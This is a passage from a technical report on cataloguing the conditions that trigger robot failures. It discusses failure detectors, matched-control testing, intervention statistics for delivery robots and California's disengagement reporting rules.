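*RAFAIL* (2026), which presents another failure detector, notes that a harmless change in the scene can set off an alert while a subtle but serious error goes unnoticed. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, address the first problem with a detector called FIDeL, which works in four stages:

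1. From at most a few dozen demonstrations, FIDeL learns what each patch of the camera image normally looks like at each moment of the task.
2. During a run, it finds the moment in the demonstrations that best matches the current image and measures the remaining mismatch by optimal transport, the method that FLOAT also uses.
3. It compares the mismatch with a threshold. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold from demonstrations that FIDeL held back, so that normal runs exceed it only at a chosen rate.
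4. If enough patches exceed their thresholds, a vision-language model receives a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from the demonstrations and a heatmap of the differences. It then judges whether the deviation is harmless or a failure.

Rolland and colleagues first tested the anomaly score by itself, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous image scores higher than a normal one. Guessing gives 50%. FIDeL scored 70.5% on BotFails, their own collection of ten household and industrial tasks, compared with 65.2% for the next best method. On a soldering task performed by a learned policy, it scored 86.7%, compared with 82.6%.

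The researchers then counted only real failures as correct detections, so harmless anomalies became false alarms. As a result, the share of non-failure images that FIDeL did not flag fell by 23 percentage points on the soldering task when it ran without the language model. With the language model, the complete system flagged 85.8% of failure images and did not flag 74.8% of the others. The filter also discarded a few real failures.

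A false alarm rate of a quarter on non-failure images is high for finding an onset. If the alarms were independent, ten normal images would have only about a 5% chance of producing none. Neighbouring images resemble each other, so the real chance is probably higher, but an engineer should still look for a sustained run of flagged images and not just the first.

FIDeL's harmless deviations include stray screws on the work surface and a person walking in the background. A monitor should ignore these, but an engineer building a catalogue should keep them in the scene description because they could later contribute to a failure. For example, a filter could reasonably discard a bright lamp as harmless in itself, seconds before the lamp contributes to a failure.

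FIDeL can also miss sequence errors, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong order, because it compares individual moments. *RoboVAD* (2026) provides videos of robot arms with failures labelled frame by frame, which researchers could use to compare onset methods directly.

### Describing and grouping events

Operators can sort events themselves by choosing a code when they take over. This takes little effort, and the operator may know things the sensors missed. But if the menu has only entries such as "bottle", "cup" and "other", the operator can't record that a lamp contributed to the failure. A busy operator may also choose the first code that roughly fits.

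Software can also group events without a preset menu of categories, by clustering those whose images or descriptions have similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers like those that FLOAT compares. But it may group events by the objects in them. When Gupta and colleagues applied BERTopic, which clusters text this way, to explanations of kitchen failures, the keywords for one group included "bread", "slice" and "toaster". A toaster could be involved in a missed grasp, a wrong plan or a fall, which would need different tests.

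In Gupta and colleagues' method, a vision-language model first writes an explanation of each failure. A language model then proposes several sets of categories, merges them into one and assigns each explanation to the categories that fit best. It marks explanations that fit no category as outliers. These are worth keeping because they may be the first examples of a rare condition.

The comparison used 100 simulated failures for which experts had defined eight categories. The merged set scored 1.0 for coverage of those categories, compared with 0.9 for an average single attempt and 0.63 for BERTopic, although the language model that created the categories also judged the matches. When assigning failures to categories, the language model achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 85.5%, compared with 32.4% for a method that chose the category with the most similar embedding.

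The explanations are less reliable. Agreement with experts fell from 76% on the simulated failures to 57% on 30 real ones, even though the model received the robot's action plan as well as the images. Gupta and colleagues warn that such models can produce plausible but incorrect explanations. A category that looks coherent could therefore include misdiagnosed failures, so a person should watch a sample of clips from each group before anyone plans a test.

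Even imperfect categories can be useful. Gupta and colleagues studied a simulated robot that kept colliding with things in offices, and found groups of collisions involving features such as thin protruding objects and featureless walls. After they collected 40,000 extra training samples near such features, the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples from all over the building reduced it only to 34%. This suggests that the groups reflect real weaknesses, though it doesn't confirm any one condition.

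The software reports each category's share of all failures. To propose a condition, an engineer also needs data from runs without interventions, so that the intervention rate when a circumstance was present can be compared with the rate when it was absent. This comparison still has the log's biases described earlier, and it doesn't count failures that were missed.

### The condition and its cause

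Automatic categories often mix different parts of a failure. Among Gupta and colleagues' examples, "thin protruding objects" describes the surroundings, "insufficient following distance" describes behaviour, and "perception failures" describes a weakness in the system. A catalogue needs separate fields for these because they are tested differently. An engineer can test a condition by changing the scene and keeping the policy fixed, and a weakness by changing the system and keeping the scenes fixed.

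Wang and colleagues did the second in their mobile manipulation study. The "interventions" in their paper are additions to the robot's software, not human takeovers. The original system completed 19 of 100 runs. They then added four components one at a time, reran the same 100 starting situations, and sorted the newly successful runs by how they had previously failed.

| Component added | Successes in 100 runs | Recovered planning failures | Recovered navigation and positioning failures | Recovered manipulation failures | Successes lost |
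|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task guides from demonstration videos | 25 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory of earlier images | 29 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Adjustment of the robot's base | 40 | 0 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Adjustment of the gripper | 47 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Of the 40 recoveries, 29 were of the type the added component was meant to address. If moving the base turns a failure into a success, poor positioning probably contributed to that failure. However, only the base adjustment produced a statistically clear gain as a single step, and the gains may depend on the order in which the researchers added the components. The experiment also doesn't identify which kitchen layouts lead to poor positioning, information the condition field would need.

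Fixing one weakness can make another appear worse. Manipulation failures rose from 43 to 47 as the system improved, partly because 12 runs that had previously failed in planning or navigation now reached the manipulation stage and failed there. An engineer who saw only the totals might conclude that the new components had made the robot worse at manipulation.

### Tracing a failure to training demonstrations

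An insufficiency may come from the training data. Engineers could look for it by retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn, but *TUCO* (2026), which selects simulated demonstrations for robot training, notes that repeated retraining is expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect from a tiny change in the weight of one training example:

influence of example z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

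Here, f is the measure of performance and ℓ(z) is the policy's training error on the example z. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) describes how that error changes with the policy's parameters. The matrix H describes the curvature of the total training error, so −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) is how the parameters would shift if the example counted slightly more. Multiplying by ∇f converts the shift into a change in performance. A positive result means giving the example more weight should raise f.

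A robot's success depends on a whole sequence of actions, so *ATHENA* (2026), which applies influence functions to VLA models, argues that a demonstration's score should reflect task performance and not the error at individual steps. *CUPID* (2025) does this with recorded runs of the policy:

influence of a demonstration = average over runs of (R / T) × (sum of its influences on the run's actions)

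R is the result of a run and T is its length in steps. The sum pairs every step in the demonstration with every step in the run, and measures how the demonstration affected the probability of each action the robot took. If a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1, a demonstration that made the actions in failed runs more likely gets a negative score. For the kitchen arm, the lowest scores might go to demonstrations with tall cans, where it learned to grip at a height that doesn't work for bottles.

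The method ranks existing demonstrations, so it can't directly identify a kind that is missing. If no demonstration included a clear bottle, an engineer would have to infer that gap from the can demonstrations near the bottom of the list. The method also needs runs with known outcomes, and a takeover ends a run before its outcome is known. Its mathematics assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error where the curvature is well behaved, so for large policies the scores are better treated as hypotheses to test by retraining.

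### Testing a condition beside a matched control

A lower success rate under a condition isn't enough to confirm that the condition triggers failures. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one policy succeeded in 96.75% of standard simulated tasks and 80.03% of altered versions, but it cautions that the categories of alteration differed in difficulty and composition, so comparing them does not establish causality. A matched control avoids this problem by keeping everything the same except the condition.

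*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) built 8,000 such pairs in simulation. Both runs in a pair have the same task, starting state, random seed and policy, and they take the same actions until the gripper approaches an object. Then one thing changes in one of the runs, such as the target's position, the camera's viewpoint or the lighting, while the other run continues normally. All fourteen policies did worse with the changes, losing between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points of success.

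The results for MolmoAct2, the policy with the highest success rate after the changes, show why the control matters.

| | Succeeded with the change | Failed with the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded without it** | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| **Failed without it** | 264 | 1,309 |

The policy failed 2,645 times with a change, but in about half of those cases it also failed without one. An engineer who had run only the changed scenes would have attributed all of these failures to the changes. The pairs with different outcomes provide the evidence of an effect. If the changes had no effect, about as many pairs should switch from success to failure as from failure to success. Here, 1,336 switched to failure and 264 switched to success. McNemar's test calculates how unlikely that imbalance would be if the changes had no effect.

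One pair of runs proves little. When Zhang and colleagues moved the camera partway through 1,000 runs of another policy, HiMem-WAM, its success rate barely changed (72.5% without the move and 72.6% with it), yet 66 runs switched from success to failure and 67 switched the other way. Someone who had looked at only one of those 66 could have recorded a camera move as a confirmed condition.

A condition also needs a precise description. Each type of change came in two versions that differed in, for example, direction or distance, and some policies' success rates differed by more than 30 percentage points between the two. The versions also used different scenes, which may explain part of the gap, but "the camera moved" is probably too vague for a catalogue entry.

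*LIBERO-MAX* is entirely simulated. Its automatic checks cover things like visibility and collisions, but they don't prove that every altered task is still possible, and human review of whether the tasks are possible is incomplete. Nobody can reproduce the first half of a run exactly on a real robot, but engineers can mark the positions of objects, alternate between the condition and the control, and repeat the comparison many times.

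### Why each entry needs a policy version

The same condition can disable one policy and hardly affect another. When Zhang and colleagues started runs with the camera already moved, the success rate of a policy called X-VLA fell from 68.2% to 1.3%, while HiMem-WAM's fell only from 72.5% to 68.8%. Even policies with identical training data can fail differently. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes six such policies on a task with a bowl, one of which missed the bowl nine times as it approached, while three never did.

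Training can also remove a failure. Larchenko and colleagues had AI agents review earlier runs and write notes on where the policy failed, then gave the notes to the monitor to help it spot failures. They had to trim the notes as training progressed because early failures had stopped occurring. The notes did not help in the eight trials they report, on two tasks that involved attaching parts; the system scored zero, as the policy had on its own.

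A catalogue should keep old entries and mark them as fixed in a particular version, although trimming makes sense for notes that a monitor reads during a run. Later training could bring a weakness back, and the old entry describes the test that would reveal it. For each recorded run, Larchenko and colleagues saved the code revision, the settings and a checksum that identifies the exact trained policy. They also saved the state of the simulated scene every 30 steps so that they could restart a run close to a failure. A company with real robots can't restore a physical scene this way, but it can record the version details and photograph the scene.

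### From a log row to a catalogue record

In the kitchen arm's log row, the operator's stated reason for taking over was that the arm couldn't see the bottle. Starting from that row, an engineer cuts out a clip that begins a minute before the takeover. The operator took over only once for this bottle, so the engineer has no takeovers to merge. The engineer marks the onset at the moment progress stopped.

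The description reads: "Full clear bottle under the counter lamp. Depth image has a gap where the bottle stands. Arm dips repeatedly, then grips the cap." This takeover belongs to a group of 122 from 400 attempts on clear bottles, all with build 41 of the policy. When the engineer divides the attempts by lighting, takeovers are much more common under the lamp (84 of 150 attempts, or 56%) than elsewhere (38 of 250, or 15%).

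The lamp is mostly on in the evening, when a different operator works, so the difference could come from the operator. The engineer therefore sets up 100 pairs of runs with bottles of cold water. Each pair uses the same bottle in the same position, once with the lamp on and once with it off, in random order. Nobody takes over, and a run counts as a failure if the bottle tips.

| | Lamp on: upright | Lamp on: tipped |
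|---|---|---|
| **Lamp off: upright** | 36 | 52 |
| **Lamp off: tipped** | 4 | 8 |

The arm tips 60 bottles with the lamp on and 12 with it off. The lamp alone might cause this, so the engineer also runs 100 attempts under the lamp with opaque bottles of the same shape. Only three tip, so the condition needs both the clear plastic and the lamp.

| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Condition | Clear plastic bottle under the counter lamp; tested only with full bottles |
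| Insufficiency | Suspected: the depth camera loses clear plastic in bright light, and the training data include few clear bottles |
| Behaviour | The arm dips repeatedly, grips the cap and tips the bottle |
| Exposure | 150 of the 400 logged attempts on clear bottles |
| Evidence | 84 takeovers in 150 attempts; 60 of 100 bottles tipped with the lamp on and 12 of 100 with it off; 3 of 100 opaque bottles tipped under the lamp |
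| Severity | A scald if the drink is hot |
| Policy version | Build 41 |
| Status | Condition confirmed; insufficiency untested; repeat the paired test on each new build |

The insufficiency is still only suspected because the tests changed only the scene, not the robot. To check it, the engineer could repeat the 100 runs under the lamp with a depth camera that works better on clear plastic, or with a policy retrained on more clear bottles. If the new camera made no difference but the retraining did, the engineer should record the training data as the weakness.

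## Remote operators behind commercial robots

Testing a condition against a matched control requires access to the robot, its recordings and the exact version of its policy. Outsiders rarely have any of these for commercial robots, so they must rely on figures the companies publish. Pavement delivery robots are a useful case because one company has released several figures for the same fleet.

### Baemin's robots in Seoul

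Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery app Baemin, started a commercial robot service on 25 February 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *B Mart Orders Delivered by Robots*. Its robots, named Dilly, carry groceries from a Baemin store to customers in two neighbourhoods of Seoul's Gangnam district. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports how the service had changed by December 2026.

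| | At launch | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 4 | More than 20 |
| Delivery radius | 1.5 km | About 2.5 km |
| Autonomous distance per month | 56 km | More than 7,000 km |
| Robots per operator | 2 or 3 | More than 20 |
| Remote interventions per delivery | No figure given | About one-eighth of the launch level |
| Share of distance without intervention | No figure given | 99.2% |

Each operator was handling more than ten robots by April 2026, and the fleet has driven over 40,000 km autonomously, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) in the newspaper Electronic Times.

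The 99.2% is a share of distance, although the headline on Lee's article presents it as a share of journeys, which could be very different. At 7,000 km a month, the remaining 0.8% is about 56 km under human control, as much as the whole fleet drove autonomously in a month at launch. The number of takeovers in those 56 km depends on how long each one lasts, which Lee does not report.

The table below compares three lengths, assuming that each order involves 2 km of driving (3,500 orders a month) and that one operator is on duty for 14 hours a day, the robots' current working hours.

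| Assumed length of a takeover | Takeovers per month | Takeovers per order | Implied takeovers per order at launch | Average gap between takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 11,200 | 3.2 | 26 | 2 minutes |
| 20 metres | 2,800 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 9 minutes |
| 200 metres | 280 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 90 minutes |

If each takeover covered 20 metres, a person could have been involved in up to 80% of orders, compared with at most 8% if each covered 200 metres. The headline would also be right only if operators drove the robot the entire way on 28 orders and not at all on the other 3,472. The 5-metre row seems unlikely because it implies 26 takeovers per order at launch, but the figures don't rule out either of the other rows.

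Measuring by distance also leaves out the time robots spend standing still. Twenty robots working 14 hours a day work a total of 8,400 hours a month. An earlier version of Dilly moved at 4 to 5 km/h, according to Asia Business Daily's *Delivery Robot from Baemin Navigates Apartment Complex*. At 5 km/h, 7,000 km takes 1,400 hours, a sixth of the total. The other hours include waiting for orders, loading and any time spent stuck. If a robot stalls at a kerb for ten minutes and an operator then drives it two metres, only the two metres count against the 99.2%.

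### A change in who starts the help

As interventions per delivery fell, the operators' job also changed. At launch, they had to watch every robot continuously. Lee reports that the monitoring system now assigns them a task only when a robot needs intervention, so the service has gone from largely human-gated to robot-gated. Kim Byung-oh, head of the company's robotics laboratory, says it has "gradually transferred decisions once made by people to the system".

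This kind of change can reduce interventions even if the robot is no better. Suppose Dilly, left alone, would fail on 20 of 200 deliveries. Operators who watch continuously catch 18 of those failures and also step in on 54 deliveries that would have gone well, making 72 interventions. The new software requests help for 9 of the failures and raises no false alarms. Interventions fall to one-eighth, from 72 to 9, but missed failures rise from 2 to 11.

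Other figures make such an extreme case unlikely. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17% while the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17%. If the software had often left robots stuck, deliveries would probably have become slower. But a robot that cuts in front of a pedestrian loses no time, so delivery times are weak evidence of how often that kind of failure happens.

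The one-eighth figure combines the change in monitoring with changes to the robots and their maps. Woowa Brothers now updates its maps with data from daily deliveries, including construction work and road conditions. In an interview with 전 (2026), *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*, Kim described a new model with a better processor, more sensors and a rear camera that covers a blind spot.

Operators probably intervene more often in total than they did at launch, even at an eighth of the old rate. Monthly autonomous distance has grown 125-fold. Allowing for longer trips, orders may have grown about 107-fold, which would mean roughly 13 times as many interventions. The true multiple is probably lower, because people may have driven much of the distance at launch, and the 56 km launch figure excludes that distance. Still, the company's engineers may have more failures to study now than at launch.

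New conditions could push the rate back up. Kim told 전 that the robots already did about 99% of the driving themselves, and that his team was working on the rest, including more stable driving in bad weather. He also expects robots to deliver in weather that is hard for human riders. Lim (2026) reports in *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* that the company plans to deliver to apartment doors next year, which will expose the robots to lifts and corridors.

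### Serve's one-third reduction

In December 2026, the US company Serve Robotics announced its Shared-Space Foundation Model, which replaces hand-written navigation rules with a learned policy that uses cameras and lidar (a laser sensor). Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that the early rollout reduced supervisor interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. Rojas does not state the starting rate, the period, or whether interventions were counted per delivery, per kilometre or per hour.

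Whether interventions are counted per kilometre or per hour matters because the robots also became faster. A robot that travels at 3 km/h and needs help once an hour needs help every 3 km. If it speeds up to 4.5 km/h and still needs help once an hour, it needs help every 4.5 km. Interventions per kilometre have fallen by a third, but the supervisor is as busy as before. Serve's robots became faster only in crowded places, so speed probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, but it could explain part of it if Serve counted by distance.

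*From Imitation to Alignment* reports a research experiment in which fine-tuning a pavement robot's policy on people's corrections reduced the real-world intervention rate by 40.0% and a normalised version of the rate by 52.1%. A company could make the same improvement look larger or smaller by publishing only one of these figures.

NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* reports that Serve's robots have made more than 100,000 deliveries since 2021, with a completion rate of 99.8%. A delivery is still complete if a supervisor frees a stuck robot and the food arrives, so the rate measures the robots and their supervisors together. It doesn't show how often supervisors helped.

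BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* criticizes the lack of public figures for Serve's intervention rate, its robots' downtime and the denominator needed to calculate an incident rate. On Serve's investor call for the third quarter of 2025, someone asked whether buying the robotics company Vayu had improved the ratio of people to robots. Management replied that it was too early to give figures, according to the summary in StatementDog's *Serve Robotics Inc (SERV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

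전 reports that Starship Technologies, a larger operator, has more than 3,000 robots in eight countries and has made over 10 million deliveries. These figures measure how much the robots are used but not how often humans intervene.

### What the robot reports and what it overlooks

In *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*, Streeter (2026), Serve's head of safety, writes that a robot flags a problem when it detects that it can't get through or that its safety limits prevent it from continuing. A remote supervisor then gives "corrective guidance". If the robot detects an impact, the system escalates the event at once. A supervisor reviews it and, if necessary, passes it to a response team, which decides whether someone needs to collect the robot. Staff then look for the root cause before the robot returns to service.

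Streeter describes looking for a root cause only in the more serious events. This is a sensible use of staff time, but routine requests are probably far more numerous and may include the repeated circumstances that a catalogue needs. An engineer could group those requests automatically and investigate only the largest or most worrying groups.

A robot can request help only for trouble that its software recognises. A delivery robot developer writing in The Robot Report worries about robots entering an emergency area, crossing a crime scene or rolling into unmapped roadworks where wet cement looks like ordinary pavement. A robot could mistake the cement for pavement with high confidence and not request help until its wheels sink in. The developer proposes having a larger model in the cloud interpret the whole scene.

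Rojas describes a failure made public by a widely viewed video, in which a Serve robot in Los Angeles repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Serve said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely, and that a safety system meant to predict people's intentions and yield to them had instead caused the robot to get in the man's way. This explanation is more useful to an engineer than most company statements because it includes both a circumstance and a weakness. The scooter may have triggered the failure, and a test could compare it with a pedestrian following the same path at the same speed.

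Supervisors can also make mistakes or be out of reach. Serve's annual report for 2024, available from CapEdge, lists errors by human supervisors and in network connectivity among the company's uncertainties. If a robot gets stuck in an underpass with no mobile signal, no operator can intervene, so a count of remote interventions would make the underpass look safe.

Coco Robotics, another delivery company, has operators monitor its robots remotely. In *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy*, the company's chief AI scientist, Bolei Zhou, writes that the operators can take over or give guidance when a robot meets an uncertain or ambiguous situation (Zhou, 2025). At the time, Coco was still developing methods for its robots' control policy to learn directly from these interventions. Zhou gives no intervention rate.

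### Help that a rule requires

An operator might also step in because a regulator or the company requires it, for example to approve every road crossing. In the probability model, *s* and *f* are then both 1, so the intervention rate is 100% however good the robot is.

Rojas's article supports the claim that remote help for Baemin's robots tends to cluster at crosswalks, construction zones and sudden obstacles. According to its headline, remote staff steer the robots through every crosswalk, but that is hard to reconcile with Baemin's figures. If people control 0.8% of the distance, they control an average of 8 metres per kilometre, which is less than the width of many roads. A robot that crossed one 10-metre road per kilometre under human control would already exceed that average.

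Operators could still be approving each crossing while the robot drives itself, because an approval doesn't add to the distance under human control. An earlier Baemin robot could use crosswalks in South Korea only after the government approved a trial under its regulatory sandbox, which permits tests that the ordinary rules would not allow. Asia Business Daily's *Oh? Dilly is coming!* describes this as permission for the service to operate on crosswalks, not a requirement that someone approve each crossing.

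Where approval is compulsory, every crossing produces a log entry, so engineers can count how many crossings the robot faced, a figure that is usually missing. If an operator approves 980 of 1,000 crossings immediately and holds the robot back at 20, engineers can examine those 20 for triggering conditions. The other 980 go ahead, so their outcomes show how the robot performs in situations that an operator considered safe.

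Each entry therefore needs a field recording whether a rule required the intervention. Without it, an engineer could conclude that crossings are the robot's greatest weakness. If the regulator later dropped the requirement, the intervention rate would fall immediately and the robot would appear to have improved.

### Help from passers-by

Some help comes from people who don't work for the company. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a delivery robot lying face down on a pavement in Los Angeles, unable to right itself. A passer-by, Jag Gonzalez, who had rescued at least one other robot before, turned it over so it could continue. Three hours later, he saw a man kicking the same robot on another corner. People in several US cities attacked delivery robots during 2026.

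A remote operator can see that a robot has tipped over but can't lift it. If someone pushed the robot, its policy didn't cause the fall, but tipping still belongs in a catalogue of failure conditions because a robot lying across a pavement could trip someone or block a wheelchair.

Rojas mentions research on online videos of delivery robots in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot. Once it was moving again, one of them walked along with their arms around it. Other researchers watched robots in the street and saw stuck ones block part of the path until people freed them. This is direct evidence that robots get stuck and that strangers help them, but it doesn't show how often, and people are more likely to post a video of a stuck robot than of one driving past.

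Help from strangers can also distort the company's log. If a stranger pushes a robot off a kerb before an operator responds, the recording may show wheels spinning and then normal driving. An engineer could easily count this as an unaided recovery and conclude that operators should wait longer before intervening. Camera footage or a sudden movement that the motors didn't produce would reveal the push.

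### Humanoids in factories and kitchens

Remote help for humanoid robots serves a similar purpose, but a stall can be more disruptive. Sacra's investment research report *Human Intervention Powers Humanoid Autonomy* discusses Foundation, whose first fleet of humanoids is going to a carmaker. One stalled robot there can stop the work before and after it on the line, so a remote operator would clear the problem quickly, much as a floor supervisor would. Sacra also describes interventions as a way for humanoid companies to record rare failures and retrain their robots. The report is an analyst's view of a business strategy, and it doesn't establish how often operators help or whether the retraining works.

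The cost of a stoppage probably affects what such a log records. Operators under pressure to keep a line moving may take over when a robot hesitates for only a few seconds, which would raise *f* for harmless pauses. They have less reason to intervene when it moves quickly and carelessly but keeps up with the line. The same would apply to a warehouse picking arm that feeds a conveyor.

Robot.com, formerly the delivery company Kiwibot, had placed nearly 40 wheeled humanoids with about a dozen customers by June 2026, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). Physical Intelligence, which developed RECAP, is building a custom model for the humanoids. At a golf course in New York, one of them loads food into delivery robots. If it loads a drink at an angle and the drink spills halfway across the course, the humanoid's recording would contain the mistake, even though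 the spill happened in the delivery robot. To trace the spill to that mistake, an engineer would need to link the two robots' logs by order number.

### Situations named so far

Public accounts mention many situations in which robots need help or could cause harm, but none of the entries below comes from a count of interventions.

| Situation | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalks, construction zones, sudden obstacles | Rojas | Press account, without counts |
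| Route the robot can't get through | Streeter | Company statement |
| Detected impact | Streeter | Company statement |
| Uncertain or ambiguous situations | Zhou | Company statement |
| Bad weather | 전 | Company interview |
| Wet cement, emergency areas, crime scenes | The Robot Report | Developer's concern |
| Mobility scooter in the robot's way | Rojas | Public video and company explanation |
| Robot stuck until pedestrians push it | Rojas | Researchers' observations of videos and streets |
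| Robot tipped over or kicked | The Business Times | Witness account and press reports |
| Stalled humanoid on a production line | Sacra | Investment research |

Most of these entries are too broad to test. "Crosswalk" could mean a steep kerb, a crowd, a turning car or a signal the camera can't detect against the sun. Serve Robotics already collects data on blocked areas, narrow stretches and dropped kerbs, which it shares with cities. If the company matched its robots' requests for help to those data, it could calculate how often they need help at each type of kerb and compare crossings that differ in only one respect.

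## Disengagement reports from robotaxi tests with safety drivers

For more than a decade, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report when a person took over, whereas delivery robot companies choose which figures to publish. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published these disengagement reports every year, and they form the largest public record of human takeovers from an automated machine. In most of the tests, a safety driver sat behind the wheel, watched the road and took control when necessary. In 2026, the DMV replaced the reports with new ones that cover a different set of events.

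### What counted as a disengagement

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode either when a failure of the technology was detected or when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For cars without a driver, the second condition was that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required the deactivation.

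Every company with a testing permit had to file a report by 1 January, covering the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the company gave:

- whether the car was capable of driving without a driver, and whether it had one at the time
- the type of place (interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility)
- who started the disengagement (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger)
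- the facts that caused it, in plain language, including any weather, road surface, traffic, construction, emergency or collision involved.

The company also reported how many miles each car drove autonomously each month. Reports for 2015 to 2017 included the driver's reaction time after an alert, which averaged about 0.85 seconds. Later forms did not include reaction times.

The definition left companies a lot of discretion. Suppose a delivery van stopped in the lane, the test car seemed slow to brake, and the driver took over. The company had to decide whether safety required the takeover and whether the takeover had to be immediate. If it decided the car would have braked in time, it could leave the event out of its report.

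### The last annual reports and the new rules

The California DMV released its latest annual figures on 20 February 2026. Cars with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads between 1 December 2024 and 30 November 2025, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The total excludes tests in other states and on private roads. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements once a service moved from a testing permit to a deployment permit. The department warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

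These are probably the last annual disengagement reports. New rules that took effect on 28 April 2026 no longer require them, and the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets 26 August as the start of monthly reporting. Disengagements from December 2025 onwards would have gone into the annual report due in January 2027, so the public record may have a gap of almost nine months.

| | Old disengagement reports | New system failure reports |
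|---|---|---|
| Event | The technology failed, or safety required the driver to take over | The driver took over in response to a system failure |
| Frequency | Annual | Monthly |
| Time | Date | Date and time of day |
| Place | One of six types | Coordinates, precise to about 11 metres |
| Cause | Free text | One or more of nine codes |

Some commenters on the draft rules had asked for the change to avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations", according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* adds that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also describes the old rule as covering every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, although the rule's own wording is narrower. If companies' readings of the rule differed this much, they were not all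 counting the same events.

The new definition of a system failure may make the record less useful for finding triggering conditions. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines this as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. But a functional insufficiency, such as a tendency to misjudge cyclists, involves no malfunction. The definition also covers performance that is "degraded or inhibited", so a company could report a misjudged cyclist, but it could also argue that nothing had failed.

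A second new report could fill part of this gap. Companies must now report hard braking by the automated system on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts as hard if it exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour). Each entry gives the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and how fast the car was closing on it, or records that the system recognised no object. Unlike a takeover, a braking event doesn't depend on how cautious the driver is. However, the report excludes roads with lower speed limits and cases where the car should have braked but didn't.

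### Rates over mileage

Because the old reports included mileage, statisticians could estimate how disengagement rates changed over time. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles*, studied four companies from December 2017, when exact dates became available, to November 2019. Their data contained 479 disengagements in about 4.3 million miles. The model multiplies two quantities:

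expected disengagements on a given day = fleet's rate on that day × thousands of miles the car drove

If the fleet's rate is 0.1 per thousand miles, a car that drives 50 miles a day should disengage about once every 200 days. Hong and colleagues let the rate change over time but assumed it was the same for every car in a fleet. They checked this assumption by letting some cars be more prone to disengagement than others, and found little sign of such differences. They then fitted each company's data with three standard curves from software reliability research and a more flexible one.

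The estimated disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles for Waymo and from 0.2 to 0.05 for Cruise, while Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Pony AI's rate fell from 10 to 0.1, but this is based on very little driving. All of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that averaged about 10 miles a day. Waymo's decline may not have been steady. The published parameters of its best-fitting standard curve give a rate of about 0.08 at the start, 0.09 after eight months and 0.06 at the end, but they are uncertain enough that the rate could have fallen continuously.

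Hong and colleagues interpret a falling disengagement rate as an improvement in the technology. But the rate may also fall because drivers come to trust the car, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out, or because the company changes the threshold at which the system disengages itself. Moving the tests to easier roads could also lower the rate, and the data don't include the speed or the surroundings.

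The 2017–2019 rates are old, and there are few current ones to compare them with. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the DMV's data to calculate rates for Nuro, which is working with Uber on a robotaxi service.

| Company | Period | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Dec 2017–Nov 2019 | 0.08 | 12,099 |
| Cruise | Dec 2017–Nov 2019 | 0.12 | 8,303 |
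| Pony AI | Dec 2017–Nov 2019 | 0.23 | 4,439 |
| Zoox | Dec 2017–Nov 2019 | 0.59 | 1,686 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 0.49 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 1.55 | 646 |

Nuro's disengagement rate more than tripled in a year, while its mileage fell. Its cars may have become worse, or Nuro may have moved to harder streets, tested newer software or told its drivers to be more careful. The table doesn't show which of these happened, nor does it show that Nuro's cars in 2025 were worse than Zoox's in 2018.

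### Causes in companies' own words

Researchers have also used the free-text descriptions to try to find out why the cars disengaged. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, collected reports from 2014 to 2020. They removed descriptions shorter than five words and all reports from Apple and Uber, which repeated the same text many times. This left 14,282 reports.

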